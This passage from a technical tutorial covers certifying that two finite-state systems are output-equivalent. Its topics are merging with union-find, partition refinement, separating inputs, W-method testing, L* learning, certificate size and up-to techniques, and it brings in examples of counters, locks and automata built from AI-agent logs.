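    for each input symbol a: put (δ(s, a), δ′(t, a)) on the list
report that the systems are output-equivalent
```

For the modulo-6 counter and the three-state counter, there are six merges.

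| Pair | Outputs | Set after merging |
|---|---|---|
| (0, A) | yes, yes | {0, A} |
| (1, B) | no, no | {1, B} |
| (2, C) | no, no | {2, C} |
| (3, A) | yes, yes | {0, 3, A} |
| (4, B) | no, no | {1, 4, B} |
| (5, C) | no, no | {2, 5, C} |

After the last merge, input 1 leads back to (0, A). States 0 and A are already in the same set, so the list is now empty and the algorithm reports that the systems are output-equivalent. The sets form the same partition that splitting found for the combined system.

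If the original is instead the modulo-7 counter, the algorithm goes on to merge 6 with A, then reaches the pair (0, B) and reports a conflict. As in Rot's search, the sequence of inputs that led to the conflict is a separating input.

If the algorithm finds no conflict, the final sets form a valid partition. Each merged pair has equal outputs, and its next states are in the same set on every input, because the algorithm has processed every pair on the list. Any two states in a set are linked by a chain of merged pairs, so both properties hold for them too. The start states are in the same set, so the partition certifies that the systems are output-equivalent. The list of merged pairs is also a valid certificate, and often a shorter one, for a checker that can fill in these chains.

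### What union-find saves

For the two counters, the union-find structure saves no work, because the algorithm merges all six pairs that a joint run can reach. It saves a lot of work for two cycles of 1,000 and 999 states, all with the same output. A joint run visits 999,000 pairs before it repeats, but the algorithm stops after at most 1,998 merges, because there are 1,999 states and each merge reduces the number of sets by one.

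In general, two systems with n states between them allow at most n − 1 merges, and each merge adds k pairs to the list. Union-find operations take almost constant time on average, so the total time is almost proportional to kn, as *Checking NFA equivalence with bisimulations up to congruence* (Bonchi and Pous, 2013) explains. This is less than the lower bound for splitting because merging doesn't find the coarsest partition.

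Union-find is hard to run on many processors at once, so Heemstra and colleagues left it out of their GPU version, which stores every pair it reaches. That version handled a system with 1.07 billion states in about four minutes, but the tests compared each system with itself, so there were only as many pairs as states. For two different systems, such as the two cycles, the number of pairs can be as large as the product of their state counts.

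### Choosing between them

Splitting is the right choice when there is no replacement yet, or when the goal is the smallest one. It also shows which states are interchangeable throughout the system. Merging tests only the match between the two start states and the matches that follow from it. If we compare the modulo-6 counter with a copy of itself, merging pairs each state with its copy and stops after six merges. This shows that the two are output-equivalent, but not that states 0 and 3 behave alike or that three states would be enough.

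For a yes-or-no question about two given systems, merging is usually preferable because it considers only reachable states and stops at the first conflict. Bonchi and Pous also point out that merging can compute transitions as it goes, whereas minimisation algorithms generally need the whole system from the start. If a program generates the states on demand and the systems differ after a few inputs, merging may find the conflict after constructing only a small part of either system.

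## Finding a separating input, and what testing alone can show

A certificate may be rejected because it is faulty, even though the claim is true. The single pair (0, A) failed because other pairs were missing, but a surplus pair can also cause a rejection. Adding (0, B) to the six correct pairs for the modulo-6 counter and the three-state counter makes the output check fail, because state 0 outputs "yes" and B outputs "no". No joint run from the start states reaches (0, B), so this failure is not evidence against the claim.

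To prove the claim false, we need a separating input. Anyone can check one by running both systems on it and comparing their last outputs, so it is a certificate that the systems differ. For the modulo-7 counter, seven 1s are a separating input because they lead a joint run to (0, B).

To recover the separating input after a conflict, the merging algorithm must record which pair and input symbol led to each pair it puts on its list. It can then follow these records back to the start states and reverse the order of the symbols it finds.

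### Reading it off the rounds of splitting

Splitting also gives separating inputs if we work in rounds, as in Moore's method, and record the round that separates each pair of states. The table shows the result of splitting the states of the modulo-7 counter, numbered 0 to 6, together with those of the three-state counter.

| Round | Classes afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 (outputs only) | {0, 3, 6, A}, {1, 2, 4, 5, B, C} |
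| 1 | {0, 3, A}, {6}, {1, 4, B}, {2, 5, C} |
| 2 | {0, 3, A}, {6}, {1, 4, B}, {2, C}, {5} |
| 3 | {0, 3, A}, {6}, {1, B}, {4}, {2, C}, {5} |
| 4 | {0, A}, {3}, {6}, {1, B}, {4}, {2, C}, {5} |
| 5 | 2 and C part |
| 6 | 1 and B part |
| 7 | 0 and A part |

Two states are in the same class after round i exactly when no sequence of at most i symbols separates them. This holds for round 0 because the empty sequence shows only the states' own outputs. A longer sequence is a first symbol a followed by at most i − 1 more symbols. It separates two states if the symbols after a separate the states they move to on a, and round i splits two states if those next states are in different classes after round i − 1.

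The start states 0 and A are separated in round 7, so some input symbol must take them to states that were separated in round 6. That symbol is 1, which leads to states 1 and B. A second 1 leads to states 2 and C, which were separated in round 5, and each further 1 leads to a pair separated one round earlier. After seven 1s, the systems are in states 0 and B, whose outputs differ. No shorter sequence gives different outputs, because 0 and A had not been separated by the end of round 6.

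Hopcroft's algorithm doesn't work in rounds, so the separating sequences we get from its splits may be longer than necessary. Smetsers, Moerman and Jansen wanted shortest separating sequences for testing, so they extended the algorithm to return one for every pair of states, with the same bound on the running time (*Minimal Separating Sequences for All Pairs of States in O(m log n)*, 2018).

### How long it can be

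Let the two systems have m and n states. If all m + n states have the same output, no input separates the systems. Otherwise there are at least two classes after round 0. Each later round adds at least one class until a round changes nothing, after which no round can change anything. So if round i splits a class, there are at least i + 2 classes afterwards. There are at most m + n classes, one per state, so i is at most m + n − 2. Two systems that differ therefore differ on some input of at most m + n − 2 symbols. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves the bound this way.

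In a Mealy machine, the empty sequence produces no output, so all states begin in one class and the bound is m + n − 1.

Merging leads to the same limit. The algorithm merges every pair it passes through before a conflict, and each merge reduces the number of sets by one. At least two sets remain at the conflict, since two states have unequal outputs. The path therefore has at most m + n − 2 steps, even if it isn't the shortest.

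A shortest separating input never visits the same pair of states twice, but this fact alone only gives a bound of mn − 1. For two systems of 1,000 states each, that is 999,999 symbols instead of 1,998. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011) note in *Remarks on Separating Words* that m + n − 2 is the best possible bound. A small change to our counters gives an example that reaches it. Let the modulo-7 counter output "yes" in states 2 and 5 only, and the three-state counter in C only. The two now agree until the eighth 1, and 7 + 3 − 2 = 8. The bound is manageable for systems small enough to list, but a short circuit can describe a system with exponentially many states, and the shortest separating input can then be exponentially long too.

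### Testing a system nobody can open

Now suppose an auditor can't see the original system's transition table and can only reset the system to its start state, send inputs and watch the outputs. The simplified system, whose table is available, serves as the specification.

Given the length bound, testing can prove that the hidden system matches the specification if the auditor knows an upper limit on the hidden system's number of states. If the hidden system has at most six states and the specification is the three-state counter, any difference shows up within 6 + 3 − 2 = 7 symbols. Running all 128 sequences of seven symbols and comparing the outputs at every step is then enough. Without such a limit, no finite set of tests is enough, as the modulo-(3k + 1) counters showed.

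Even a modest limit on the number of states can leave the auditor with far too many tests to run. For example, a lock that should never open has a specification with a single state that always outputs "closed". The hidden lock, however, opens after one 12-digit code, and a wrong digit blocks it until the next reset. It needs only 14 states, one for each number of correct digits from 0 to 12 and one for "blocked". But there are 10¹² possible codes and each test can try only one, so trying them all at a thousand tests per second would take almost 32 years. Given the lock's table, the merging algorithm would find the code after at most 13 merges. Vaandrager and Melse point out that Moore used combination locks as an example in 1956, so he already knew about this explosion in the number of tests.

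No test method can avoid this, because any untried code could be the right one. A method can still avoid unnecessary tests when the limit is close to the size of the specification.

### The W-method

M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently devised the W-method in the 1970s. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, describe it for systems with outputs on states. It needs two sets of input sequences, both of which include the empty sequence:

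- C contains a sequence leading to each state of the specification.
- W contains a separating sequence for each two states of the specification.

If the specification is minimal and the hidden system has at most e more states, the tests are all sequences formed by joining a member of C, up to e + 1 arbitrary symbols, and a member of W, in that order.

For the three-state counter, the set C can contain the empty sequence, 1 and 11. The set W can contain the empty sequence, which separates state A from the other two states, and 1, which separates state B from state C. With e = 0, four tests remain after we remove those that are the beginning of a longer test: 01, 101, 1101 and 1111. Any system with at most three states that passes these four tests is output-equivalent to the counter.

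To see why the method works, suppose the hidden system passes all its tests. After any member of C and up to e + 1 further symbols, its state gives the same outputs on W as the specification's state. No two specification states agree on all of W, so each hidden state reached this way matches exactly one specification state, its partner. The members of C lead to n different partners, where n is the number of specification states, and therefore to at least n different hidden states. At most e reachable hidden states are still missing, and each further symbol allowed reaches at least one of them until none are left, so e symbols are enough to reach them all. The remaining symbol tests every transition out of the reachable states and shows that it leads to a state with the right partner.

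The partners thus define a state map from the hidden system's reachable states to the specification. Together, the tests and the assumed limit prove that a valid certificate exists, even though the auditor has never seen a hidden state.

The modulo-6 counter has three more states than the specification, so e = 3 and the suite grows to 32 tests. Each extra state doubles the number of tests in this example, so 30 extra states would require more than four billion. In general, each extra state multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of input symbols. The size of the specification matters much less, because the suite grows only polynomially with it when e is fixed.

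The test results don't show whether an auditor has set the limit too low. The modulo-10 counter that outputs "yes" in states 0, 3, 6 and 9 passes all 32 tests because its output is first wrong after ten 1s, and no test has more than seven symbols.

### Where a limit could come from

A small limit on the number of states is hard to justify for a closed box. Vaandrager and Melse note that each added yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. Hierons and Mousavi mention in *FSM Testing Without Apartness* that a faulty transition to a wrong state can also give the tested system more states than its specification.

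The proof above uses the limit on the number of states only to show that every hidden state lies within e steps of a state that some member of C reaches. Vaandrager and Melse propose the weaker assumption that this condition holds, with no separate limit on the number of states. A model of the FreeBSD 10.2 TCP server, a program that manages internet connections, has 55 states and 13 input symbols. For e = 2, the new assumption allows hidden systems with up to 9,309 states, whereas the old one allowed 57.

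The tests stay the same, so auditors who already use the W-method get the stronger result without running extra tests. The result also holds for two refinements of the method, Wp and HSI. Three other methods, H, SPY and SPYH, use fewer tests by relying on the limit in other ways, and Vaandrager and Melse found faulty systems that satisfy the new assumption but still pass the test suites these methods produce.

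The number of tests still grows exponentially with e, and the auditor still misses a 12-digit lock, because its open state is 12 steps from the start. The new assumption is plausible for accidental faults near familiar behaviour, though Vaandrager and Melse leave open how often faulty real systems satisfy it. It is much less plausible when someone may have hidden the deviation on purpose.

Huang and Peleska (2026), in *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines*, suggest another way to get a limit: static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. They also cover inputs with infinitely many possible values, such as the integers. If the analysis supplies every condition on the input and every output formula that the program may use, a finite set of representative inputs can replace the infinite range. In one of their examples, with six conditions and five formulas,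 the integers −11, −2, 7 and 14 are enough. These proofs depend on both the analysis and the tests.

Knowledge of how a system fails can also shorten the tests. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2026) studies systems in which every output after an error is also an error, as when a network connection has closed. Tests of such systems can stop at the first error. If the auditor also knows in advance exactly which sequences cause errors, they can drop more tests. In a toy version of the TLS security protocol, the suite shrinks from seven tests to one. The shorter suite is complete only for systems that behave as assumed.

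### Learning the simplified system from the box

So far the auditor has had a specification to compare with the hidden system. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, constructs one using two kinds of query about that system. In a membership query, the algorithm submits an input sequence and receives the output that follows it. In an equivalence query, it submits a complete system and receives either confirmation that the system is correct or a separating input.

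L* keeps a table with a row for each input sequence it has explored and a column for each continuation it has tried. It treats sequences with equal rows as the same state. If extending a sequence by one symbol gives a row that isn't in the table yet, L* adds it as a new state. If two sequences have equal rows but the same symbol takes them to different rows, L* adds a column in which their entries differ.

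Suppose the box contains the modulo-6 counter. L* first queries the outputs after the empty input, 0 and 1. The output after 1 differs from the other two, so L* adds a second state. Two more queries show that 10 and 11 both give "no". L* then proposes a system that outputs "yes" until the first 1 and "no" forever after. The equivalence query rejects this system and returns 111 as a separating input, so L* adds rows for 11 and 111. The inputs 1 and 11 both give "no", but one more 1 gives "no" after 1 and "yes" after 11, so L* adds a column for the continuation 1.

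| Input so far | Output now | Output after one more 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | yes | no |
| 1 | no | no |
| 11 | no | yes |
| 111 | yes | no |

The first and last rows are equal, so there are three states, and L* proposes the three-state counter, which is correct. But the modulo-7 counter would have given the same answers, because no query contained more than five 1s. L* would have proposed the same three states for it, and only the next equivalence query would have revealed the mistake.

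The guarantee therefore depends on what the answerer of that query has access to. If the answerer has the hidden system's table, merging produces either a certificate or a separating input. Otherwise a complete test suite can answer the query, but the guarantee then depends on the suite's assumption about the hidden system. Huang and Peleska combine L* with such suites. Kruger and colleagues report that, in practice, the tests account for most of the interactions with the system, and that learning a complete model of a large real system often takes more than a day.

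Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, prove separately when L* stops and when its result is correct. They wrote L* in Lean 4, a language for both writing programs and proving theorems about them, and Lean checked their proofs. L* stops, and its result never has more states than the minimal system, as long as a finite system can produce the box's outputs and every separating input L* receives is genuine. The result is also correct if the answerer approves only correct proposals. If the answerer approves a wrong one, L* stops too early, and its result has fewer states than the minimal system.

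Mascherbauer and Aichernig's demonstration uses an answerer that tries 500 random sequences of ten symbols for each proposal. For a language whose minimal system has four states, L* found all four. The general correctness theorem doesn't cover this run, since random tests can miss a difference. They could still prove this result correct because they knew a four-state system for the language, which an auditor of an unknown box doesn't, and could compare the sizes. They leave an answerer based on the W-method to future work.

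### Automata built from the logs of AI agents

Often an auditor has only records of past runs and can't choose the inputs. In 2026 researchers built finite-state models from the logs of language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task step by step with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built automata from twelve public collections of logs. They replaced each message with a label for the kind of activity, such as "search" or "edit", and made one state for each activity plus a start state. A transition from one state to another means that the second activity directly followed the first in the logs. They left out most transitions that occurred only once. The automata have 7 to 43 states.

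On new logs that Cho and colleagues had set aside, these small automata had a transition for at least 99.7% of the steps on average. They also rejected at least 99.9% of real logs whose steps had been put in random order, so they don't simply allow everything. With added statistics for each state, such as error rates and message lengths, a classifier could often tell failed runs from successful ones. The probability that it ranked a random failed run above a random successful one was as high as 0.94 on one collection, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

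None of this makes an automaton equivalent to the agent. The state records only the last activity, so earlier activities don't affect the model's predictions. Its predictions of the next step were practically the same as those from a table of how often each activity follows each of the others. If we apply the same construction to the outputs of our modulo-6 counter on a long run of 1s, we get a model in which only "no" can follow "yes", but either output can follow "no". This model fits every run of 1s, but it also allows ten "no"s in a row, which the counter never produces on such a run.

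On its own, the fit to the logs predicted failure no better than chance. In one group of customer-service tasks, a single automaton built from the logs of four language models fitted each model's logs perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the sequence of activities more than the model does. A perfect fit therefore can't show which of the four models produced a log, let alone that two of them would act alike in a new situation. Cho and colleagues state that their method recovers which activities followed which in the logs, not the system that generated them.

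In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent trying to break into 12 deliberately vulnerable machines, with 20 runs on each. They used a language model to sort the commands and responses into categories, then learned a Markov chain (a set of states with a probability for each transition) for each machine. Unlike the activity automata, these chains can have several states for the same category when what follows it differs.

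The chains were useful as explanations and as advice. On one machine, for example, the agent took the direct route to full control in only 30% of cases after discovering it. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues turned the chains into hints for a much smaller language model, its success rate rose from 3 out of 60 runs to 17 out of 60 with the best of four kinds of hint, and fell to 1 out of 60 with the worst. They don't claim that a chain is equivalent to the agent, and 20 runs couldn't establish that it is.

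More logs or better predictions wouldn't close this gap, because accuracy is an average over the inputs that occur. Someone who types random digits into the 12-digit lock and always predicts "closed" will be wrong about once in 10¹² attempts, but someone who knows the code can make that prediction fail every time. Models of neural networks have the same weakness, since a wrong finite-state controller can fit every short training run.

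## Measuring the certificate's size and reducing it

A certificate can be longer than a set of tests or logs because it covers all inputs rather than just some. It has to deal with every state the original can reach, so a large system may need millions of entries. The certificate's length also depends on its format and on how much the checker can work out from the two systems themselves.

### Counting the bits

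A state map from n states to k classes is a list of n entries with k possible values each. There are kⁿ such lists, so specifying one takes about n log₂ k bits. The original system's transition table has n|I| entries, where |I| is the number of input symbols. Each entry is one of n states, so the table takes about n|I| log₂ n bits. In a relation between systems of m and n states, each pair takes about log₂ m + log₂ n bits.

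The table below applies these formulas to the modulo-6 counter and to a counter modulo 3·2²⁰, which has 3,145,728 states. The larger counter also outputs "yes" at multiples of 3, so the three-state counter correctly replaces both.

| Object | Modulo 6 | Modulo 3·2²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| State map to the three-state counter | 10 bits | 5.0 million bits |
| The same map written as pairs | 25 bits | 73 million bits |
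| Transition table of the original | 31 bits | 136 million bits |

The pairs take more space because each one names its original state, while a state map lists its entries in a fixed order.

If there are no more classes than original states, a state map is at most as long as the transition table's column for one input symbol. A relation can be far longer than the systems it relates. With one input symbol, the earlier cycles of 1,000 and 999 states have transition tables of about 20,000 bits in total, but the relation that pairs all their states has 999,000 pairs and takes about 20 million bits.

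### A rule in place of the list

For the large counter, the rule "take the remainder on division by 3" gives the state map in a few symbols instead of three million entries. This rule works only because each state's number is also its count.

Suppose someone shuffles the state numbers at random. The renamed system gives the same outputs as before and still has a state map to the three-state counter, but the map divides the 3,145,728 numbers into three equal groups with no visible pattern. There are about 2 to the power 4,985,839 such divisions, and a random shuffle is equally likely to produce any of them.

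There are too few short descriptions to cover all these maps. Only 2ᴸ − 1 binary strings have fewer than L bits, and each can describe at most one map. The plain list takes about 4,985,861 bits, so fewer than one map in a hundred million can have a description at least 50 bits shorter than the list.

This argument works for any description language, including any programming language, as long as we choose it before the shuffle. The choice makes little difference, because the lengths of a string's shortest programs in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string (Bédard, 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*).

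The argument doesn't show which maps are incompressible. Li and Vitányi (1995), in *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity*, note that only finitely many strings can be proved incompressible. A map that looks random may have a short description that is hard to find. For instance, if a program shuffled the states using a 128-bit key, the program and the key describe the whole map, but someone without the key might never discover this. Bédard also proves that no program can compute the length of the shortest description of every string. In practice, we can therefore report only the length of an actual certificate in a stated format.

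### What the transition table already determines

Besides the certificate, a checker has the original's transition table and outputs. A short program can compute the coarsest valid partition from these by splitting, as described earlier. The same program works for every renamed counter, so the five-million-bit state map adds almost no information once we have the table and outputs.

This doesn't contradict the counting argument, which applies to the map on its own. A lemma in *Average-Case Complexity of Shellsort* extends that argument to cases with extra information, but only if the information is the same for every map, and the renamed transition table changes with the map. Every renaming produces a different table, so most of these tables need about 63 million bits even in the best possible format, and those bits already determine the map.

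A partition that isn't the coarsest can carry a little extra information, because the table doesn't determine which valid partition someone has chosen. The large counter has 21 valid partitions, one for each counter modulo 3·2ʲ with j from 0 to 20, so specifying one takes fewer than five bits.

The state map is still useful because it saves the checker work. With the map, the checker makes 9,437,185 comparisons for the large counter: one for the start states, one for each state's output and two for each state's transitions. A thousand processors could split these comparisons and do fewer than 10,000 each. Without the map, the checker has to find the classes itself. If it finds them by following a joint run from the start states, it needs more than three million steps in sequence, because the states form a single long cycle.

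For systems listed state by state, checking a finished partition takes only modestly less work than computing one with Hopcroft's splitting algorithm. The work falls by a factor proportional to log₂ n, where n is the number of states. For three million states, log₂ n is about 22.

Length alone is therefore a misleading measure of a certificate. The instruction "compute the coarsest partition and compare" is short, but it leaves all the work to the checker. The remainder rule is equally short, and the checker can evaluate it with one division per state. An arithmetic proof can also replace the separate checks. Because 3 divides 3·2²⁰, adding 1 to the count always adds 1 to the remainder modulo 3, including when the counter returns to zero. Such proofs matter most for systems too large to list. Any report of a certificate's length should also give the time needed to check it.

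### When the smallest system is large

Sometimes the smallest correct replacement is large, so no certificate format helps much. We can find the replacement's size without constructing it, by counting the input histories that must lead to different states.

Two input sequences x and y are indistinguishable if the original gives the same output after xz as after yz, for every continuation z. If x and y are indistinguishable, so are xa and ya for any symbol a, because following xa and ya with z is the same as following x and y with az. We can therefore group indistinguishable sequences into classes and use the classes as states. The class of x gives the original's output after x, and on input a it moves to the class of xa.

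As in the minimality proof for splitting, an output-equivalent system must be in different states after two distinguishable histories. The number of classes therefore equals the number of states in the minimal system. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Li and Vitányi state it for languages, where some finite automaton recognizes a language exactly when there are finitely many classes.

A system that outputs "yes" exactly when the n-th symbol from the end of the input so far was 1 needs at least 2ⁿ states. If two sequences of n bits differ in position i, then after the same i − 1 symbols are added to both, position i is the n-th from the end and the outputs differ. All 2ⁿ sequences must therefore lead to different states. That many states are also enough, because the system can store the last n symbols, starting with n zeros. For n = 40, the transition table would take up about 11 terabytes.

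This system still has a short description, since a program that keeps the last n symbols takes only a few lines. But if the output depends on those symbols through an arbitrary table, with a "yes" or "no" for each of the 2ⁿ possibilities, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible tables, each producing different behaviour. By the same counting argument as for the shuffled maps, most of these behaviours have no description much shorter than 2ⁿ bits. For n = 20, an exact replacement for most of these systems needs about a million bits, whether we write it as a table, a program or a neural network.

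In other cases, no finite system is enough. Li and Vitányi consider the language of sequences of k zeros followed by k ones, where k is at least 1. After k zeros, the system's state determines k, because we can feed it ones and count how many it takes to get the first "yes". A finite number of states can't distinguish infinitely many values of k. Even if the system only has to be correct for k up to a million, it needs at least a million states.

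### Leaving out pairs that follow from others

A relation can also be much larger than the systems require. One example is a pair of cycles, with 7 states p₀ to p₆ and 11 states q₀ to q₁₀, that start in p₀ and q₀ and move forward one state on every input. All the states have the same output. Since 7 and 11 have no common factor, a joint run visits all 77 pairs before it repeats, and an ordinary bisimulation must list them all.

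The merging algorithm needs only the first 17 pairs, from (p₀, q₀) to (p₂, q₅). There are 18 states altogether, and each of these pairs merges two sets, so after 17 merges all the states are in one set. The next pair would be (p₃, q₆). The checker can derive it from the 17 pairs on the list, through this chain:

p₃ – q₃ – p₀ – q₀ – p₄ – q₄ – p₁ – q₁ – p₅ – q₅ – p₂ – q₂ – p₆ – q₆

Each link in the chain is a listed pair, read in either direction. The 77 pairs take about 483 bits, and the 17 pairs take about 107.

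We place the two systems side by side and write δ for the transitions of both. Let e(R) contain every state paired with itself and every pair of states connected by a chain of pairs from R. A relation R is a bisimulation up to equivalence if the two states in every pair in R have equal outputs and, on each input, move to a pair that is in e(R) but not necessarily in R.

If such an R contains the two start states as a pair, the systems are output-equivalent, because e(R) is an ordinary bisimulation. This holds by the same argument as for the merging algorithm's final sets, since if every listed pair has equal outputs and connected next states, so do the two ends of any chain of listed pairs. The checker can merge the pairs in R with a union-find structure and then test whether each pair of next states is in the same set, so it never has to list e(R).

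The limit on merges applies here too, so two systems with m and n states need at most m + n − 1 pairs. A listed pair is unnecessary if the other pairs already connect its states. For the two cycles, a partition is even shorter, because all 18 states are in one class and there is no need to list each state's class.

### Which omissions are safe

Bonchi and Pous pointed out that Hopcroft and Karp's merging algorithm had implicitly used this technique since 1971. The technique is one of many up-to techniques, which are rules that let a certificate omit pairs the checker can derive from those listed. Each rule needs its own proof because plausible rules can be wrong.

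For example, it is not always safe to omit a pair just because all its next pairs are on the list. Suppose the original alternates between state S, which outputs "yes", and state T, which outputs "no", while the replacement has one state Y, which always outputs "yes". The list contains only (S, Y). Its next pair is (T, Y), whose only next pair is (S, Y). The rule would therefore let us omit (T, Y), even though T and Y have different outputs.

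Bonchi and Pous use a general condition, called compatibility, that excludes such rules. They say that a relation R progresses to a relation R′ if the two states in each pair of R have equal outputs and, on every input, move to a pair in R′. Let f(R) be the set of pairs that a rule f derives from R. The rule is compatible if adding pairs to R never removes pairs from f(R), and if f(R) progresses to f(R′) whenever R progresses to R′.

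Suppose that R progresses to f(R), so that R is a valid certificate under the rule. Since f is compatible, f(R) progresses to f(f(R)), which progresses to f(f(f(R))), and so on. The union of all these relations is an ordinary bisimulation that contains R, because each pair in the union has equal outputs and its next pairs are also in the union. The faulty rule isn't compatible because it can derive pairs with unequal outputs.

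Compatible rules are convenient because applying one after another gives another compatible rule. Reversing pairs and joining two pairs into a chain are both compatible for deterministic systems, which gives another proof of the result for e(R). But compatibility depends on how an algorithm defines progress. *Outrunning Big KATs* (2026), which presents faster methods for deciding whether two programs are equivalent, uses a definition under which joining pairs into chains is not compatible. Its correctness proof instead relies on a weaker condition that still justifies using union-find.

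### Combining sets of states

A stronger technique can be used when the states have more structure. In a nondeterministic automaton, a state can have several next states for the same input symbol, or none. The automaton accepts a sequence if at least one run on it ends in an accepting state. We can turn the automaton into a deterministic system whose states are sets of the original states. After each input, the current set contains every state the automaton could be in, and the output is "yes" if the set contains an accepting state. An automaton with n states can produce up to 2ⁿ sets.

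If X and Y are two of these sets, the next set of X ∪ Y is the union of their next sets, and X ∪ Y outputs "yes" exactly when X or Y does. So if X₁ is equivalent to Y₁ and X₂ is equivalent to Y₂, then X₁ ∪ X₂ is equivalent to Y₁ ∪ Y₂. Bonchi and Pous add this rule to the rules for chains and call the result bisimulation up to congruence. The certificate can omit any pair that the checker can derive by forming unions and chains.

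The paper gives a family of examples in which this makes the certificate exponentially shorter. The first automaton starts with both x and y as possible states, and each can stay where it is on any input. On input 1, x can also move to x₁, and on input 0, y can also move to y₁. Each further symbol, whether 0 or 1, moves one state along the chain, up to the accepting states xₙ and yₙ. The branch from x accepts when the n-th symbol from the end was 1, and the branch from y accepts when it was 0, so together they accept every sequence of at least n symbols. The second automaton accepts the same sequences with one chain, from z to zₙ. On either input, its start state z can stay where it is or move to z₁.

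The current set in the first automaton records the last n symbols, since it contains xⱼ if the symbol j places from the end was 1 and yⱼ if it was 0. An ordinary bisimulation needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 pairs, and chains alone don't reduce this number. Up to congruence, 2n + 1 pairs are enough. For n = 2, they are:

| Set in the first automaton | Set in the second automaton |
|---|---|
| {x, y} | {z} |
| {x, y, y₁} | {z, z₁} |
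| {x, y, x₁} | {z, z₁} |
| {x, y, y₁, y₂} | {z, z₁, z₂} |
| {x, y, y₁, x₂} | {z, z₁, z₂} |

An ordinary bisimulation would also have to pair {x, y, x₁, y₂} and {x, y, x₁, x₂} with {z, z₁, z₂}, but the checker can derive both pairs. According to the table, {x, y, x₁} and {x, y, y₁} are both equivalent to {z, z₁}, so they are equivalent to each other. Adding y₂ to both sets shows that {x, y, x₁, y₂} is equivalent to {x, y, y₁, y₂}, which the table pairs with {z, z₁, z₂}. Adding x₂ instead gives the other missing pair.

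For n = 20, the certificate has 41 pairs instead of 2,097,151. This reduction requires chains. Bonchi and Pous note in *Hacking Nondeterminism with Induction and Coinduction* (2015) that with unions but no chains, the number of pairs can't stay proportional to n.

Kappé and colleagues apply the same idea to regular expressions, which are formulas that describe languages. They use it to prove that (a + b)\* and (a\*b)\*a\* describe the same language, namely all sequences of a's and b's.

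### What a shorter list costs

Union-find can't test whether a pair of sets follows from the certificate's list by unions and chains, so Bonchi and Pous enlarge both sets and compare the results. If a set contains all of X and the pair (X, Y) is on the list, the checker adds Y to it, and if it contains all of Y, the checker adds X. It repeats this until neither set changes. The tested pair follows from the list exactly when the two enlarged sets are equal.

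With r pairs on the list and N states in the two automata, each test takes at most about r²N steps. In the example with n = 20, the bound for all 82 tests is almost nine million steps. Checking the long list takes about four million lookups, so the short certificate might not be quicker to check, even though it has only 41 pairs. For n = 30, the bounds are about 42 million steps for the short certificate and four billion lookups for the long list.

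Bonchi and Pous compared their search algorithm with Hopcroft and Karp's algorithm and an antichain algorithm on 1,000 random automata, each with 100 states and two input symbols. The antichain algorithm checks separately that each language contains the other. It pairs single states with sets, and drops a pair if it has another with the same state and a smaller set.

| Method | Median pairs | Most pairs | Median time | Longest time |
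|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopcroft and Karp | 58,454 | 471,727 | 0.373 s | 5.7 s |
| Antichains | 204 | 48,059 | 0.003 s | 37 s |
| Up to congruence | 36 | 70 | under 0.001 s | 0.001 s |

They gave these automata no accepting states so that no search could end early by finding a separating input. The equivalences were therefore trivially true, and one class containing every set would have certified them. The test measures how much the algorithms explore without using this fact.

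The congruence method's speed advantage depends on the automata. In *On Equivalence Checking of Nondeterministic Finite Automata*, Fu, Deng and colleagues varied the number of input symbols and the density, the average number of next states for each state and symbol. Bonchi and Pous had used two symbols and a density of 1.25, and Fu and colleagues confirmed that the congruence method works best under such conditions. But with 300 states, ten symbols and densities from 0.1 to 1.25, the antichain algorithm was 10 to 100 times faster. They attribute the congruence method's slowness to its tests for derived pairs, which have to go through the list one pair at a time.

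Automata from real verification problems were closer to the conditions that favour antichains. The collection of these automata that both teams used has densities from 0.05 to 0.49 and from 7 to 36 input symbols. On it, Fu and colleagues' antichain program was about ten times faster than Bonchi and Pous's. *Reasoning about Regular Properties* (2023), a comparison of automata tools, notes that published results on the speed of the congruence method conflict somewhat.

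Simplifying the automata first can make a sophisticated certificate unnecessary. In the exponential example, the states xⱼ, yⱼ and zⱼ have the same future for each j, so we can merge them before forming any sets. An ordinary bisimulation then needs only n + 1 pairs. Fu and colleagues recommend merging such states before every comparison, because finding them takes little computation. Merging isn't always enough. Bonchi and Pous give another family in which zⱼ can do everything xⱼ can, but not the reverse. If the checker is given this one-way relation, 2n + 1 pairs are enough, while the antichain algorithm needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 even with the same information.

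In the worst case, the lists all these algorithms build still grow exponentially with the size of the automata. Bonchi and Pous mention a method that tries every input sequence up to an exponential length instead of storing pairs. It needs little memory, but it always takes exponential time and produces no list of pairs that others can check.

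## Certifying systems too large to list

The methods so far work on a table of states, but engineers usually describe a digital circuit by its parts. The circuit stores its state in one-bit memory cells called registers, and logic gates compute the registers' next values from their current values and the inputs. A circuit with k registers has up to 2ᵏ states. With 100 registers, that is about 10³⁰, even though the circuit's description may fit on a few pages. Nobody could list a relation between the states of two such circuits pair by pair, but a short formula can often describe it.

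### The relation as a formula

The circuit in an earlier example stores the modulo-6 count in three bits and never reaches 6 or 7. Let x be the number in those bits, and let y be the number in the two bits of a circuit for the three-state counter. The formula "x < 6 and y = x mod 3" is true for six of the 32 combinations of x and y, and these are the six pairs in the original certificate. For a counter modulo 3·2²⁰⁰, only the number after the "<" sign in the formula would change.

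To check such a formula, we run both circuits side by side on the same inputs and treat them as one large circuit. Engineers add a comparator that outputs 1 whenever the two circuits' outputs differ, and call the result a miter. The circuits are output-equivalent if the comparator outputs 0 at every step, whatever the inputs. A formula R about the registers of both circuits proves this if it meets three conditions:

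- Start condition: R is true for the registers' start values.
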